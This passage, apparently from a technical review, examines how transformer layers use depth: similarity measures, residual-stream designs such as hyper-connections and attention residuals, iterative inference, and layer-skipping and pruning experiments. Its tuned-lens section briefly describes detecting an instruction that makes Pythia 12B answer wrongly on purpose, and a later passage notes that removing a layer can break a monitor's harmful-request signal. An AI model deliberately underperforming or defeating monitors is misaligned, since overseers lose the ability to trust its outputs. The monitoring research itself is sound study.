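The same controls shrink most of the differences between families, so much of what looks like a family's characteristic way of using depth comes from the length of a single token's vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's vector is about 310 times as long as the others at layer 2, and rescaling the tokens widens the model's gap from 24 to 41 per cent, close to OLMo-2's. Across all sixteen models, the gaps range from −18 to 44 per cent before rescaling and from 30 to 45 per cent after it.

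Measurements taken during training may need the same correction. OLMo-2-1B was already about 40 per cent below the baseline after 21 billion training tokens, and the larger OLMo-2 models stayed near that figure through trillions more. Pythia-1.4B went from 44 to 26 per cent below the baseline during training. With rescaled tokens, however, the finished model is 42 per cent below, so growth in the size of the first token's vector could explain most of the change. The researchers did not rescale tokens in the intermediate checkpoints.

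### Where the extra similarity comes from

The baseline assumes equal update sizes, no embedding and no correlation between updates. Gahtan and colleagues replaced these assumptions with measured values, a few at a time. With the real update sizes, the reference for Llama-3.1-8B rises from 1.94 to about 2.5, and it stays there when the embedding is included. The effective depths of all sixteen models, including Gemma-3-12B, are 17 to 77 per cent below these two references. When the calculation also includes the measured CKA between updates, Llama's reference drops to about 1.06, well below its actual effective depth of 1.48. Every other model's effective depth is also above this third reference. The similarity between updates therefore more than accounts for the extra similarity of the states, at least by CKA.

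The updates can also be scored on their own. In six of the models their effective depth was between 1.3 and 2.1. Simulated unrelated updates, in a 32-layer network 1,024 wide, scored 8.3. (With unlimited data, which would remove the finite-sample bias in CKA, they would have scored 32.)

But updates that are similar by CKA need not repeat one another. CKA doesn't change under rotation, so two layers that write perpendicular vectors can have a CKA of 1 if both spread the inputs out in the same pattern, as in the last row of the table of toy networks. Testing whether real updates repeat one another in direction requires measurements that are sensitive to direction.

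Networks with random weights had effective depths between about 1.1 and 1.5, all below the baseline, so some of this similarity seems to exist before any learning. One probable reason is that a random linear map roughly preserves the relative distances between inputs, so untrained layers that read similar states will write updates with a high CKA.

Training lowered effective depth in the Qwen3.5 models and raised it in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper divides effective depth by the number of layers, which makes these changes look small. The largest difference it finds between trained and untrained versions is 0.018. For the 24-layer Qwen3.5-2B, that means training lowered effective depth from 1.51 to 1.08.

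Dividing by $L$ also distorts comparisons between model sizes. Within Qwen3.5, models with a lower ratio tend to score higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge ($r = -0.90$ over five models). The undivided values instead rise from 1.08 in the two smallest models to 1.34 in the largest. The paper does not treat effective depth as a measure of capability.

A last experiment weakened the residual path directly. The researchers trained a 12-layer model to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, and multiplied the stream by a factor $\gamma$ each time a sublayer added its output:

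$$h \leftarrow \gamma h + \text{sublayer}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)).$$

Effective depth was 1.13 with $\gamma = 1$ (the ordinary design), 1.10 with $\gamma = 0.75$, 1.49 with $\gamma = 0.5$ and 3.2 with $\gamma = 0.25$. The networks at the two lowest settings failed to train and predicted characters no better than letter frequencies would. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that the residual path helps cause the similarity, and that reducing the similarity may conflict with stable training.

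At $\gamma = 0.75$, each layer applies the factor twice, so after six layers the direct copy of an early write has shrunk to about 3 per cent of its original size. Effective depth still didn't rise clearly, as it should have if copying alone made states similar. The CKA between neighbours remained at 0.95, while the average update grew from 32 to 82 per cent of the length of the state. In this small model, the layers must therefore have kept the states similar through what they wrote. This result comes from three runs at that setting and a single tiny dataset, so it doesn't show how much of the similarity in large models has the same origin.

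### Rotations and token averages

Like CKA, effective depth ignores rotations of a layer's activations, so a low value doesn't mean that the layers can safely be averaged. For example, the two layers of network A in the previous section have an effective depth of 1, but their average is zero for every input. Effective depth is also a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, changed the ratio of effective depth to number of layers by at most 0.002 in the three models that the paper compares.

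Averaging over tokens before computing CKA discards a different kind of information, the differences between tokens. Suppose each update has a part shared by all tokens in the passage, such as its topic, and an equally large part that is independent from token to token. The mean over 512 tokens preserves the shared part but shrinks the independent part to about 4 per cent of its size. A signal at a single token shrinks to 0.2 per cent. CKA then compares how the layers represent the passage and is barely affected by what they do at individual words.

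The control that used only the second token gives a rough estimate of this effect. It cut the gap from 41 to 16 per cent in Qwen3.5-9B and from 26 to 14 per cent in Pythia-1.4B, so each model's states at that token were less alike than its passage averages. The second token is unusual because only one token precedes it, but the results suggest that effective depth overstates the similarity a token-level monitor would encounter.

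### Hyper-connections

These baselines all assume a single stream to which every layer adds its output with weight one. In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) propose a replacement, partly because they read the high similarity of neighbouring layers as a sign that deep layers contribute less. Their design copies the embedding into $n$ parallel streams, and each layer reads from, mixes and writes to them with learned weights, as in the DeepSeek models described earlier. The model sums the streams after the last layer.

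With this design, a one-billion-parameter OLMo model with four streams reached a lower validation loss than the ordinary version (2.781 against 2.811). A version with a single stream and learned weights did slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 2.819. Zhu and colleagues also found much lower cosine similarity between the inputs of neighbouring layers, and they infer that each layer has more impact.

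That inference needs care, because reading weights can lower similarity without changing what the layers compute. Suppose one stream holds (10, 0), another holds (0, 10), and two successive layers write nothing. If the first layer reads only the first stream and the second layer reads only the second, their inputs have a cosine similarity of 0. In an ordinary transformer, the inputs to these two layers would have a cosine similarity of 1.

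Mixing the streams freely makes training unstable, because multiplying many mixing matrices can make a signal explode or vanish. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a constrained version, known as mHC. Every entry of the mixing matrix must be non-negative, and every row and column must sum to one. Each mixed stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so repeated mixing can't amplify the signal. Each layer also reads and writes with non-negative weights, so it can't read the difference between two streams. DeepSeek has published the weights of both V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another large model that uses a modified form of mHC.

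Trained models appear to make little use of this freedom. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) trained small language models with four streams and a more efficient variant of mHC. After the earliest layers, the mixing matrices were close to the identity, so they left each stream almost unchanged. One stream supplied most of each layer's input, received most of its output and grew far longer than the others. From layer 4 onwards, it also held most of the interpretable features that a sparse dictionary recovered.

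Alimaskina and colleagues then trained models with mixing only at every sixth layer. Perplexity (lower is better) went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. On a different text collection, however, the large model's perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15, so removing mixing from the other layers sometimes made predictions worse.

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 43-layer model. Mixing was modest overall, strongest in layers 0 to 21, and nearly the identity in layers 22 to 42. The paper cautions that such patterns alone don't show that the mixing is redundant, so it tests for redundancy by intervening on the running model. These interventions showed that model quality depended little on the mixing in the late layers.

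Where mixing is close to the identity, updates are simply added to each stream, with a separate weight for each stream and update. The baseline for cosine similarity then applies within each stream, so addition alone will again make neighbouring states look alike.

In an mHC model, "the state at layer $l$" has at least three meanings. It can be the full set of streams side by side, which keeps everything but takes $n$ times the storage. It can be the sum of the streams, which is closest to the ordinary $h_l$ but mostly reflects the dominant stream if there is one. Or it can be the weighted sum that the next layer reads, whose weights change with the layer and the token. A similarity figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which of these they recorded.

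### Attention residuals

Attention residuals keep one vector width but drop the fixed sum. Let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_i$ the output of sublayer $i$. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), lightly simplified, the input to sublayer $l$ is

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp(q_l \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_i))}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp(q_l \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_j))}.$$

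The vector $q_l$ is a learned parameter of the sublayer and is the same for every token. The weights still vary between tokens because the outputs $v_i$ do.

Chen and colleagues start training with every $q_l$ at zero, which gives all earlier outputs the same weight. Each sublayer's input is then the ordinary running sum divided by $l$, and since cosines ignore length, the inputs start with exactly the similarities that addition produces. Once the weights differ, the similarities no longer have to match those from addition. For example, if two successive sublayers put all their weight on different, perpendicular outputs, their inputs have a cosine of 0, regardless of what either sublayer outputs.

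The design is meant to counter the dilution described earlier. With $l$ perpendicular updates of equal size, each accounts for only $1/l$ of the squared length of an ordinary sum. Chen and colleagues tested their method on a model with 48 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. They found that it made layer outputs more even in size across depth and improved results on all the tasks they evaluated.

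*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) treats what a layer should attend over as a critical question. Neighbouring accumulated states would be nearly identical, so moving weight from one to the next would hardly change the layer's input. The outputs of individual layers can differ completely, so moving weight between them can change the input much more.

Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so large models use a block version of attention residuals. It adds the outputs within each block of layers and keeps only the total once the block is finished. Each layer then attends to the embedding, the finished totals and the partial sum of its own block. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is built on attention residuals (Kimi, 2026). Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* dates the release of its weights to 27 July 2026. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention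 Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes a stack of 93 layers that uses the block version in place of the residual sum. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* gives a block size of four transformer layers, or eight sublayers.

| Design | Examples | What the model carries past layer $l$ | Closest equivalent of $h_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | Llama, Qwen3 | One running sum | The sum itself |
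| Constrained hyper-connections | DeepSeek-V4, Motif 3 | Several parallel streams | The total of the streams |
| Block attention residuals | Kimi K3, AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | The embedding, the totals of finished blocks and a partial sum | The weighted sum that the next sublayer reads |

In a model with block attention residuals, recording the partial sum as the layer state is misleading because the sum restarts with each block. If sublayer outputs are perpendicular and equal in size, and each block has eight sublayers, the cosine between successive partial sums rises from 0.71 to 0.94 within a block, then falls to 0 when the next block begins. The drop would look like a sharp change in the model's computation, but it comes entirely from restarting the sum. Adding the embedding, the totals of the finished blocks and the current partial sum gives an ordinary running sum, with similarities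 as smooth as those in an ordinary transformer. But the model's layers weight these parts unequally, so a probe on that sum uses a vector that no layer takes as its input.

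## Whether each layer refines the same estimate

Addition alone makes neighbouring states alike, but it can't explain why the updates themselves are similar by CKA. One possible reason is that all the layers refine the same estimate. On this view, called iterative inference, a network forms a rough prediction early and each later layer corrects it slightly. Neighbouring states would then be slightly better or worse versions of the same prediction, and merging them would lose little. If each layer instead adds an intermediate result that a later layer needs, the states could look just as similar but would not be interchangeable.

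### The argument from image networks

The idea comes from residual networks for image recognition, in which each block of layers also adds its output to a running representation. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber proposed in 2016 that the blocks of such networks refine one set of features instead of building new ones. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, turned this into a statement about the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss that the network would have if it applied its output step directly to the state $h$. For a small update,

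$$\mathcal{L}(h_l) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_{l-1}) + f_l \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h_{l-1}).$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the inner product is negative when the update points downhill. Applying the formula to every layer in turn gives the final loss as the starting loss plus the sum of the inner products. Training lowers that total, so it favours updates that point downhill.

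However, this pressure applies only to the total. A layer can leave the immediate loss unchanged, or raise it, if what it writes helps a later layer lower the loss by more. The formula also drops terms that grow with the square of the update, which is reasonable only when updates are small.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks trained to classify small pictures. The cosine between a block's output and the gradient was negative for every block, and more negative for the higher ones. In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the representation drastically, with outputs up to twice as long as their inputs, while the higher blocks changed it only slightly. They conclude that lower blocks mainly learn new representations and higher blocks mainly refine them. Much of the refinement affected borderline pictures, whose predicted class would flip if a probability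 changed by less than 10 per cent. The next block often corrected their predictions, although overall accuracy hardly changed over the last few blocks.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie had offered a different account of residual networks in 2016. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the functions that two successive blocks compute, then

$$h_2 = h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2\big(h_0 + F_1(h_0)\big).$$

Information can pass through either block, both or neither, so each extra block doubles the number of routes. With 32 blocks there are about 4.3 billion routes, which pass through 16 blocks on average. Veit and colleagues therefore described a residual network as an ensemble of many shallower networks whose outputs add up. But the routes are not independent predictors. They share the same blocks, and the blocks are nonlinear, so $F_2$ applied to a sum is not the sum of $F_2$ applied to each part.

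### The tuned lens

The tuned lens brought iterative inference to language models. It repairs the logit lens by giving each layer a learned matrix $A_l$ and offset $b_l$, which translate the layer's state into the coordinates that the output step expects:

$$\mathrm{tuned}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{final}}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big).$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* trains each translation to reproduce the model's final prediction, not the correct next token. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the resulting predictions improved from layer to layer and tended to converge smoothly on the final prediction. A translation trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy.

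Refining a single estimate would produce this smooth convergence, but so would other processes. Each translation extracts whatever information in the state helps predict the final output. The predictions would therefore still improve with depth if successive layers carried out quite different steps, as long as each step left more of the necessary information in the stream.

The paper also repeats the gradient test on the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B. It treats the updates at all 2,048 positions of a text as one vector of 8,388,608 numbers and compares this with the gradient. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95 per cent of the time, though its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. Virtually all the cosines were below −0.0006, while only 5 per cent of random pairs of vectors fell below that level. Real updates and gradients probably occupy fewer directions than random vectors do, so chance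 may produce larger cosines than this comparison suggests, but it would not make nearly all of them negative.

Training therefore does seem to favour downhill updates in transformers, but this does not show that the layers do the same job. At a cosine of −0.05, only 0.25 per cent of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. If the updates of two layers shared only that component, the cosine between them would be 0.0025.

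Two layers' updates can both lower the loss and still have nothing in common. Suppose the loss is $(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2$ and the state starts at (0, 0). Layer 1 writes (1, 0), which corrects only $x$, and then layer 2 writes (0, 1), which corrects only $y$. Each update has an inner product of −2 with the gradient at the point where it is applied, and each lowers the loss by 1.

Researchers also used the tuned lens as an early monitor. They added an instruction telling Pythia 12B to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, then tried to detect the instruction from how the probabilities of the answers changed across layers. They compared this with a method that reads the full state of one middle layer. With the better of its two detectors, the tuned lens method did better on one of nine tasks, did worse on two and tied on six. It covers every layer but keeps only a few numbers from each, and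 the paper suggests combining the two methods could work better.

### Three accounts of depth

"Refining an estimate" can mean more than one thing. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three accounts of what layers contribute.

| Account | What each layer does | What happens in a deeper model | Neighbouring updates |
|---|---|---|---|
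| Composition | Builds a new result from earlier ones | New kinds of result appear after the existing ones | Depends on the task |
| Smooth path | Takes a short step along a continuous path | The steps get shorter | Nearly parallel |
| Averaging | Makes a noisy attempt at the same correction | The average includes more attempts | Only weakly related |

Liu and colleagues measured the angle between successive states for two million tokens of web text. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees. Most middle layers turned it by about 26 degrees for 99.6 per cent of tokens. The states of the other tokens stopped changing early. The ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents, where massive activations can keep a state almost constant.

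In deeper Pythia models, the average angle in the middle layers was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Addition alone would shrink the angles more slowly. If the updates were perpendicular and equal in size, and there were no embedding, doubling the depth would cut the average angle by about 29 per cent instead of half. Liu and colleagues take the shrinking angles as evidence against composition, because a deeper model that added new kinds of result should leave the early steps unchanged. The angles are reasonable evidence about how the work is spread over the layers, but weaker evidence about what the work is, because a layer that retrieves a name and writes it as one short vector would also turn the state only slightly.

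The angles between neighbouring updates were typically large, which counts against a smooth path. Liu and colleagues did not consider this decisive, because they had no reference for how large the angles should be under each account. They therefore turned to the loss of finished models. They fitted 203 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of model size with the formula

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + c_0,$$

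where $m$ is the width, $L$ the number of layers and $D$ the number of training tokens. The exponent for depth came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the depth roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on it. When the researchers left out the first and last layers, which behave differently, the exponent was 1.1 ± 0.2.

The uncertainty is hard to judge. Fits to 200 random resamples of the data gave an average exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, which doesn't agree well with the main estimate. Deeper Chinchilla models also tend to be wider, so the data separate the effects of depth and width imperfectly, and the formula assumes that these effects add.

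The exponent matters because the accounts predict different values. On a smooth path, a well-trained layer makes an error of about $1/L^2$ by replacing a short curve with a straight step. If the errors of the layers are independent, their sum grows only with the square root of their number, and near its minimum the loss rises with the square of the total error:

$$\text{loss} \sim \left(\sqrt{L}\cdot\frac{1}{L^2}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{L^3}.$$

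Under averaging, each layer attempts the whole correction and contributes $1/L$ of the result, so its error is about $1/L$:

$$\text{loss} \sim \left(\sqrt{L}\cdot\frac{1}{L}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{L}.$$

To check these predictions, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks (students) of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, its states followed a smooth path. When each layer had its own random weights, the states moved like a random walk, which no small network can follow step by step. Students of the random-walk teacher had a depth exponent near 1 in every setting. Students of the smooth teacher reached 3, but only when training converged. If the teacher's output probabilities were sharply peaked, training was slow and the exponent stayed near 1.

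The researchers chose averaging for two reasons. First, language models have an exponent near 1, whereas a fully trained smooth-path network should have 3. Second, the students of the random-walk teacher resembled language models internally. Their updates were even and shrank as depth increased, and the angles between neighbouring updates were close to 90 degrees.

The exponent alone isn't enough to choose between the accounts, because a smooth-path network with unfinished training also has an exponent of 1, and the next word in a text is often sharply predictable too. The choice therefore depends heavily on the angles between updates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

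Their example from Pythia-12B also limits the conclusion. They gave the model the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", disrupted the embeddings of the landmark's name, and restored one state at a time to see which restorations brought back the answer "Seattle". Two groups of layers mattered. An earlier group, acting on the name, retrieved information about the landmark, and a later group used the word "downtown" to extract the city. Averaging could happen within each group, but the two groups do different jobs.

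### Why attention might produce averaging

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (2026) offers a reason why layers might average. Peng, Liu and colleagues trained simplified transformers to find the two earlier items most similar to a new one and predict the mean of their labels. With softmax attention, the loss above a fixed floor fell roughly as $1/L$ for every type of data they tried. When they replaced softmax with a linear rule, which can't concentrate on a few relevant items, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers.

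The model's output is an average of $L$ predictions, one from each layer. Let $A$ be the mean squared error of a single layer's prediction, and $C$ the mean product of the errors of two different layers. The squared error of the average is then

$$\frac{A}{L} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{L}\right)C = C + \frac{A - C}{L}.$$

Errors that the layers share remain in $C$ at any depth, while errors particular to one layer shrink in proportion to $1/L$. In the experiments, $A - C$ and $C$ both settled to constants as depth grew, which produces the $1/L$ curve.

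The main experiments could not have found composition, because every layer read the same fixed inputs and the model divided every layer's output by $L$. The researchers saw similar signs after relaxing several of these restrictions, for example by letting the earlier items change from layer to layer. They caution that the mechanism may not operate in full language models. The work shows how attention can lead to averaging, but not how much of a real model's depth is used for averaging.

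### The change halfway through Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues measured how each layer of Llama 3.1 70B changes the residual stream, mostly on ten school mathematics problems. Relative to the norm of the stream, updates were fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and grew again only in the last few layers. The cosine between the update and the stream changed sign at about the same depth as the drop. Most layers in the first half, except for some near the start, tended to erase what was in the stream, while layers after the middle tended to strengthen it.

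The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping an early layer changed them a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the late layers mattered about as much for the model's output as the early ones. The researchers also skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top.

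The logit lens results were consistent with this, since the predictions began to approach the final output at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities for the next token. This supports the idea that the late layers share a target, but not that each one corrects the errors of the layer before it. If each did, skipping a layer should change what the next ones write. But the late layers hardly affect one another, so their outputs are closer to separate contributions to a sum, as in the averaging account.

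If models break hard problems into steps, harder problems should use more layers. To test this, the researchers calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. They used only 20 examples per level, so the test could have missed a small rise.

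*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports a seemingly opposite result. On eleven tasks, the examples that Pythia 12B learned later in training also needed more layers before the top prediction stopped changing, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66. Both results can be true, because small late adjustments can decide between two answers with nearly equal scores without any extra step of reasoning.

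Csordás and colleagues also used linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the much shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread similar computation over more layers. This may not be inevitable, since small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on mathematics used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same layers several times.

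### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Other work finds several steps of reasoning inside a single pass through the network. To answer "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" in two steps, a model must first find France, known as the bridge entity, and then its capital. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model in which the bridge entity had a high probability by layer 5 at the position of the first relation (here, "country"). In later layers, the probability of the final answer rose at the position of the second relation ("capital").

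This order suggests two steps but doesn't prove that the second uses the result of the first. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of such studies, cites stronger evidence that intermediate results causally influence the answer. It also describes work in which models processed even a question about a single fact in several stages, at different layers. However, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) calls it unclear whether models split multi-hop questions into steps or represent the combined relation directly.

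This is consistent with the flat depth scores of Csordás and colleagues, since a model can take two dependent steps in its first half and still use the same layers for easy and hard questions. They also found direct dependence when they removed one layer's update from the input of each later layer in turn. In a few pairs of layers, some of them far apart, the later layer depended strongly on the earlier one. These pairs are good candidates for composition, although most pairs in the network interact weakly.

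A stricter test of whether layers do the same job is to replace them with one layer that runs repeatedly. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that sharing blocks this way, without further changes, made their image networks perform badly. But in *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) tested transformers that make predictions from tables of data, and found that a single looped layer with 20 per cent of the parameters performed about as well as a six-layer model. One repeated operation is therefore enough for that task, although the original model's six layers may still have learned different operations. The paper treats iterative inference and specialised circuits as compatible explanations, and the evidence from language models also fits a mixture of the two.

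### Two senses of correlated updates

Liu and colleagues found large angles between neighbouring updates, while Gahtan and colleagues measured a CKA of 0.60 to 0.85 between neighbouring updates in six models. Both results can hold because CKA does not depend on the updates' directions. Layers that copy the same content into different directions, as in the earlier table of toy networks, write perpendicular updates with a CKA of 1.

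Two layers' updates can also be nearly perpendicular and still have a high CKA when both layers write the same weak signal in the same direction, along with a lot of unrelated noise. Suppose the signal is +1 or −1 along one direction, depending on the input, and each layer adds its own noise with a total variance of 9, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. The average cosine between the two updates is about $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, an angle of 84 degrees. But the CKA is about 0.98, because the noise has a variance of only 0.002 in each direction.

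Averaging the layers' updates strengthens the common signal relative to the noise if every layer writes that signal in the same direction. If the directions differ, a plain average brings no such gain, and a readout needs a separate direction for each layer to benefit from the extra copies.

Small cosines can also add up across many layers, so a correction that is barely visible between any two layers can dominate the sum of all the updates. For example, if 32 updates have equal length and the average cosine between all pairs is 0.1, the squared length of their sum is about four times what it would be if they were perpendicular.

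The two measurements also differ in that Liu and colleagues calculated angles token by token, whereas Gahtan and colleagues first averaged each passage over its tokens. The models were mostly different as well. Measuring both the angles and the CKA of updates on the same individual tokens would show how much of the disagreement remains. Comparing the directions that carry the common signal in each layer would then show whether the layers share a direction.

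## What happens when layers are skipped, swapped or removed

Researchers can also test layers for redundancy by removing or moving a layer and measuring what the model can no longer do. If the output hardly changes, the layer is functionally redundant for that test.

These experiments show what the model's output depends on, but a probe may depend on something else. For example, one layer might write a signal that a request is harmful, which the model never uses when predicting encyclopaedia text. Removing that layer would not worsen the model's predictions on that text, but a monitor that relies on the signal could no longer detect harmful requests.

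### How the interventions work

As before, let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the functions that two neighbouring layers compute. The two layers normally turn a state $h$ into $h + F_1(h) + F_2(h + F_1(h))$.

Skipping the first layer, also called ablating it, leaves $h + F_2(h)$. The model loses the first layer's write, and the second layer gets a kind of input it was never given in training.

Swapping the layers gives $h + F_2(h) + F_1(h + F_2(h))$. Both still run, and the result differs from the normal one by

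$$\big[F_1(h + F_2(h)) - F_1(h)\big] - \big[F_2(h + F_1(h)) - F_2(h)\big].$$

Swapping two layers is harmless when what each adds to the residual stream depends little on what the other adds. This could be true even if the two layers add different and equally essential facts.

Replacement copies one layer's weights into another layer's position, so the model runs the first layer's function twice and never runs the second's. This is the most direct test of whether two layers do the same job.

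Running $M$ layers in parallel means giving all of them the same input and averaging their output states:

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} F_i(h).$$

No layer sees what the others wrote, and the averaging also shrinks every write to $1/M$ of its size.

Early exit stops the forward pass after some layer and uses that layer's logit lens prediction as the model's output. Pruning permanently deletes layers. Researchers often train the pruned model briefly, which is called healing, so that the remaining layers can adapt.

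Two measures of damage recur. Perplexity scores a model against a real text of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead compares the altered model's distribution $q$ with the original model's distribution $p$:

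$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1. If an intervention swaps the probabilities of the wrong tokens, perplexity doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

### The case for redundancy

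Early work used models that are small by today's standards. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) dropped random layers during training so that users could remove layers later. Few alternatives did better than keeping every other layer, while removing consecutive layers hurt performance. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) chose layers by the cosine similarity between their input and output, assuming that a layer which changes little contributes little. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the first layer was crucial to perplexity, but that skipping any other layer barely raised it.

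Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turned the cosine into a score called block influence:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \text{mean of } \cos(h_{l-1}, h_l).$$

The method runs unlabelled texts through the model, scores each layer and deletes the lowest-scoring ones, with no retraining. On Llama2-7B it removed about 27 per cent of the parameters. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 45.4 to 44.0 per cent, and the average over thirteen tests fell to 86 per cent of its original value.

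That average overstates how much ability the pruned model kept. The full model already scored at chance on two of the thirteen tests, so pruning could hardly lower those scores. On XSum, where the model has to write a summary, its score fell from 19.40 to 0.67. Baichuan2-7B's score fell from 20.82 to 0.04, although the two 13-billion-parameter models in the paper kept much more of theirs.

Block influence is also based on cosine similarity, which stays high when a layer adds a small update to a large residual stream, so a low score deep in the network is weak evidence that a layer contributes little. The last layer is an exception to the idea that deep layers matter less. Removing it from Llama2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its attention raised perplexity to 7.65, so nearly all the damage came from losing the MLP.

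Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted blocks of consecutive layers. For a chosen block length $n$, they measured the angle between the states before and after every run of $n$ layers, deleted the run with the smallest angle, joined the layers on either side, and fine-tuned the model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. As they removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they removed 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the Qwen models.

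Healing makes it harder to say which layers were redundant. Gromov and colleagues found that deleting the deepest layers, except the last, worked badly at first but nearly matched the similarity method once they had healed both models. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed a random quarter of the layers of LLaMA-3-8B. After healing, the model was competitive with ones missing a carefully chosen quarter. The choice mattered when they removed half the layers. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the healed models scored 42.2 when the researchers chose layers by their effect on accuracy, 31.2 when they used cosine similarity and 20.5 when they chose at random.

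Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, kept the weights fixed and changed how the middle layers run, mainly in Llama2-7B. Skipping, reversing, shuffling and running the layers in parallel all degraded performance gradually. Shuffling did less damage than skipping, so layers still contribute something useful when they run in the wrong order. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did the most damage, and performance quickly fell to the level of random guessing. The paper concludes that middle layers share a representation space but perform different functions in it.

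The second half of that conclusion is probably right, though the test is harsher than it looks. Running one layer twenty times in a row may push the stream to values that no later layer can handle, whether or not neighbouring layers do similar work.

The parallel experiment is more relevant to averaging. Running layers in parallel did better than skipping them, except on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where performance collapsed. Feeding the averaged state back through the same parallel layers several times helped a lot, and the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after other layers have produced output they can use. There may also be a simpler reason. One pass through $M$ parallel layers adds only the mean of their updates, so it takes about $M$ passes to add as much as the original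 sequence did.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy. Changes to the first layer were catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. In the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions, which Lad and colleagues take as evidence that some operations commute.

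Lad and colleagues propose four stages, based on these and other measurements. The first layers join word pieces into whole words and names. The next ones build features of the text without getting much closer to a prediction. From about halfway, many components together turn those features into candidate next tokens, and the final layers sharpen the choice by suppressing what is no longer useful. They call the boundaries between stages fuzzy and the evidence tentative. If the scheme is roughly right, the layers on either side of the halfway point hold different kinds of information, even where removing any one of them does little harm.

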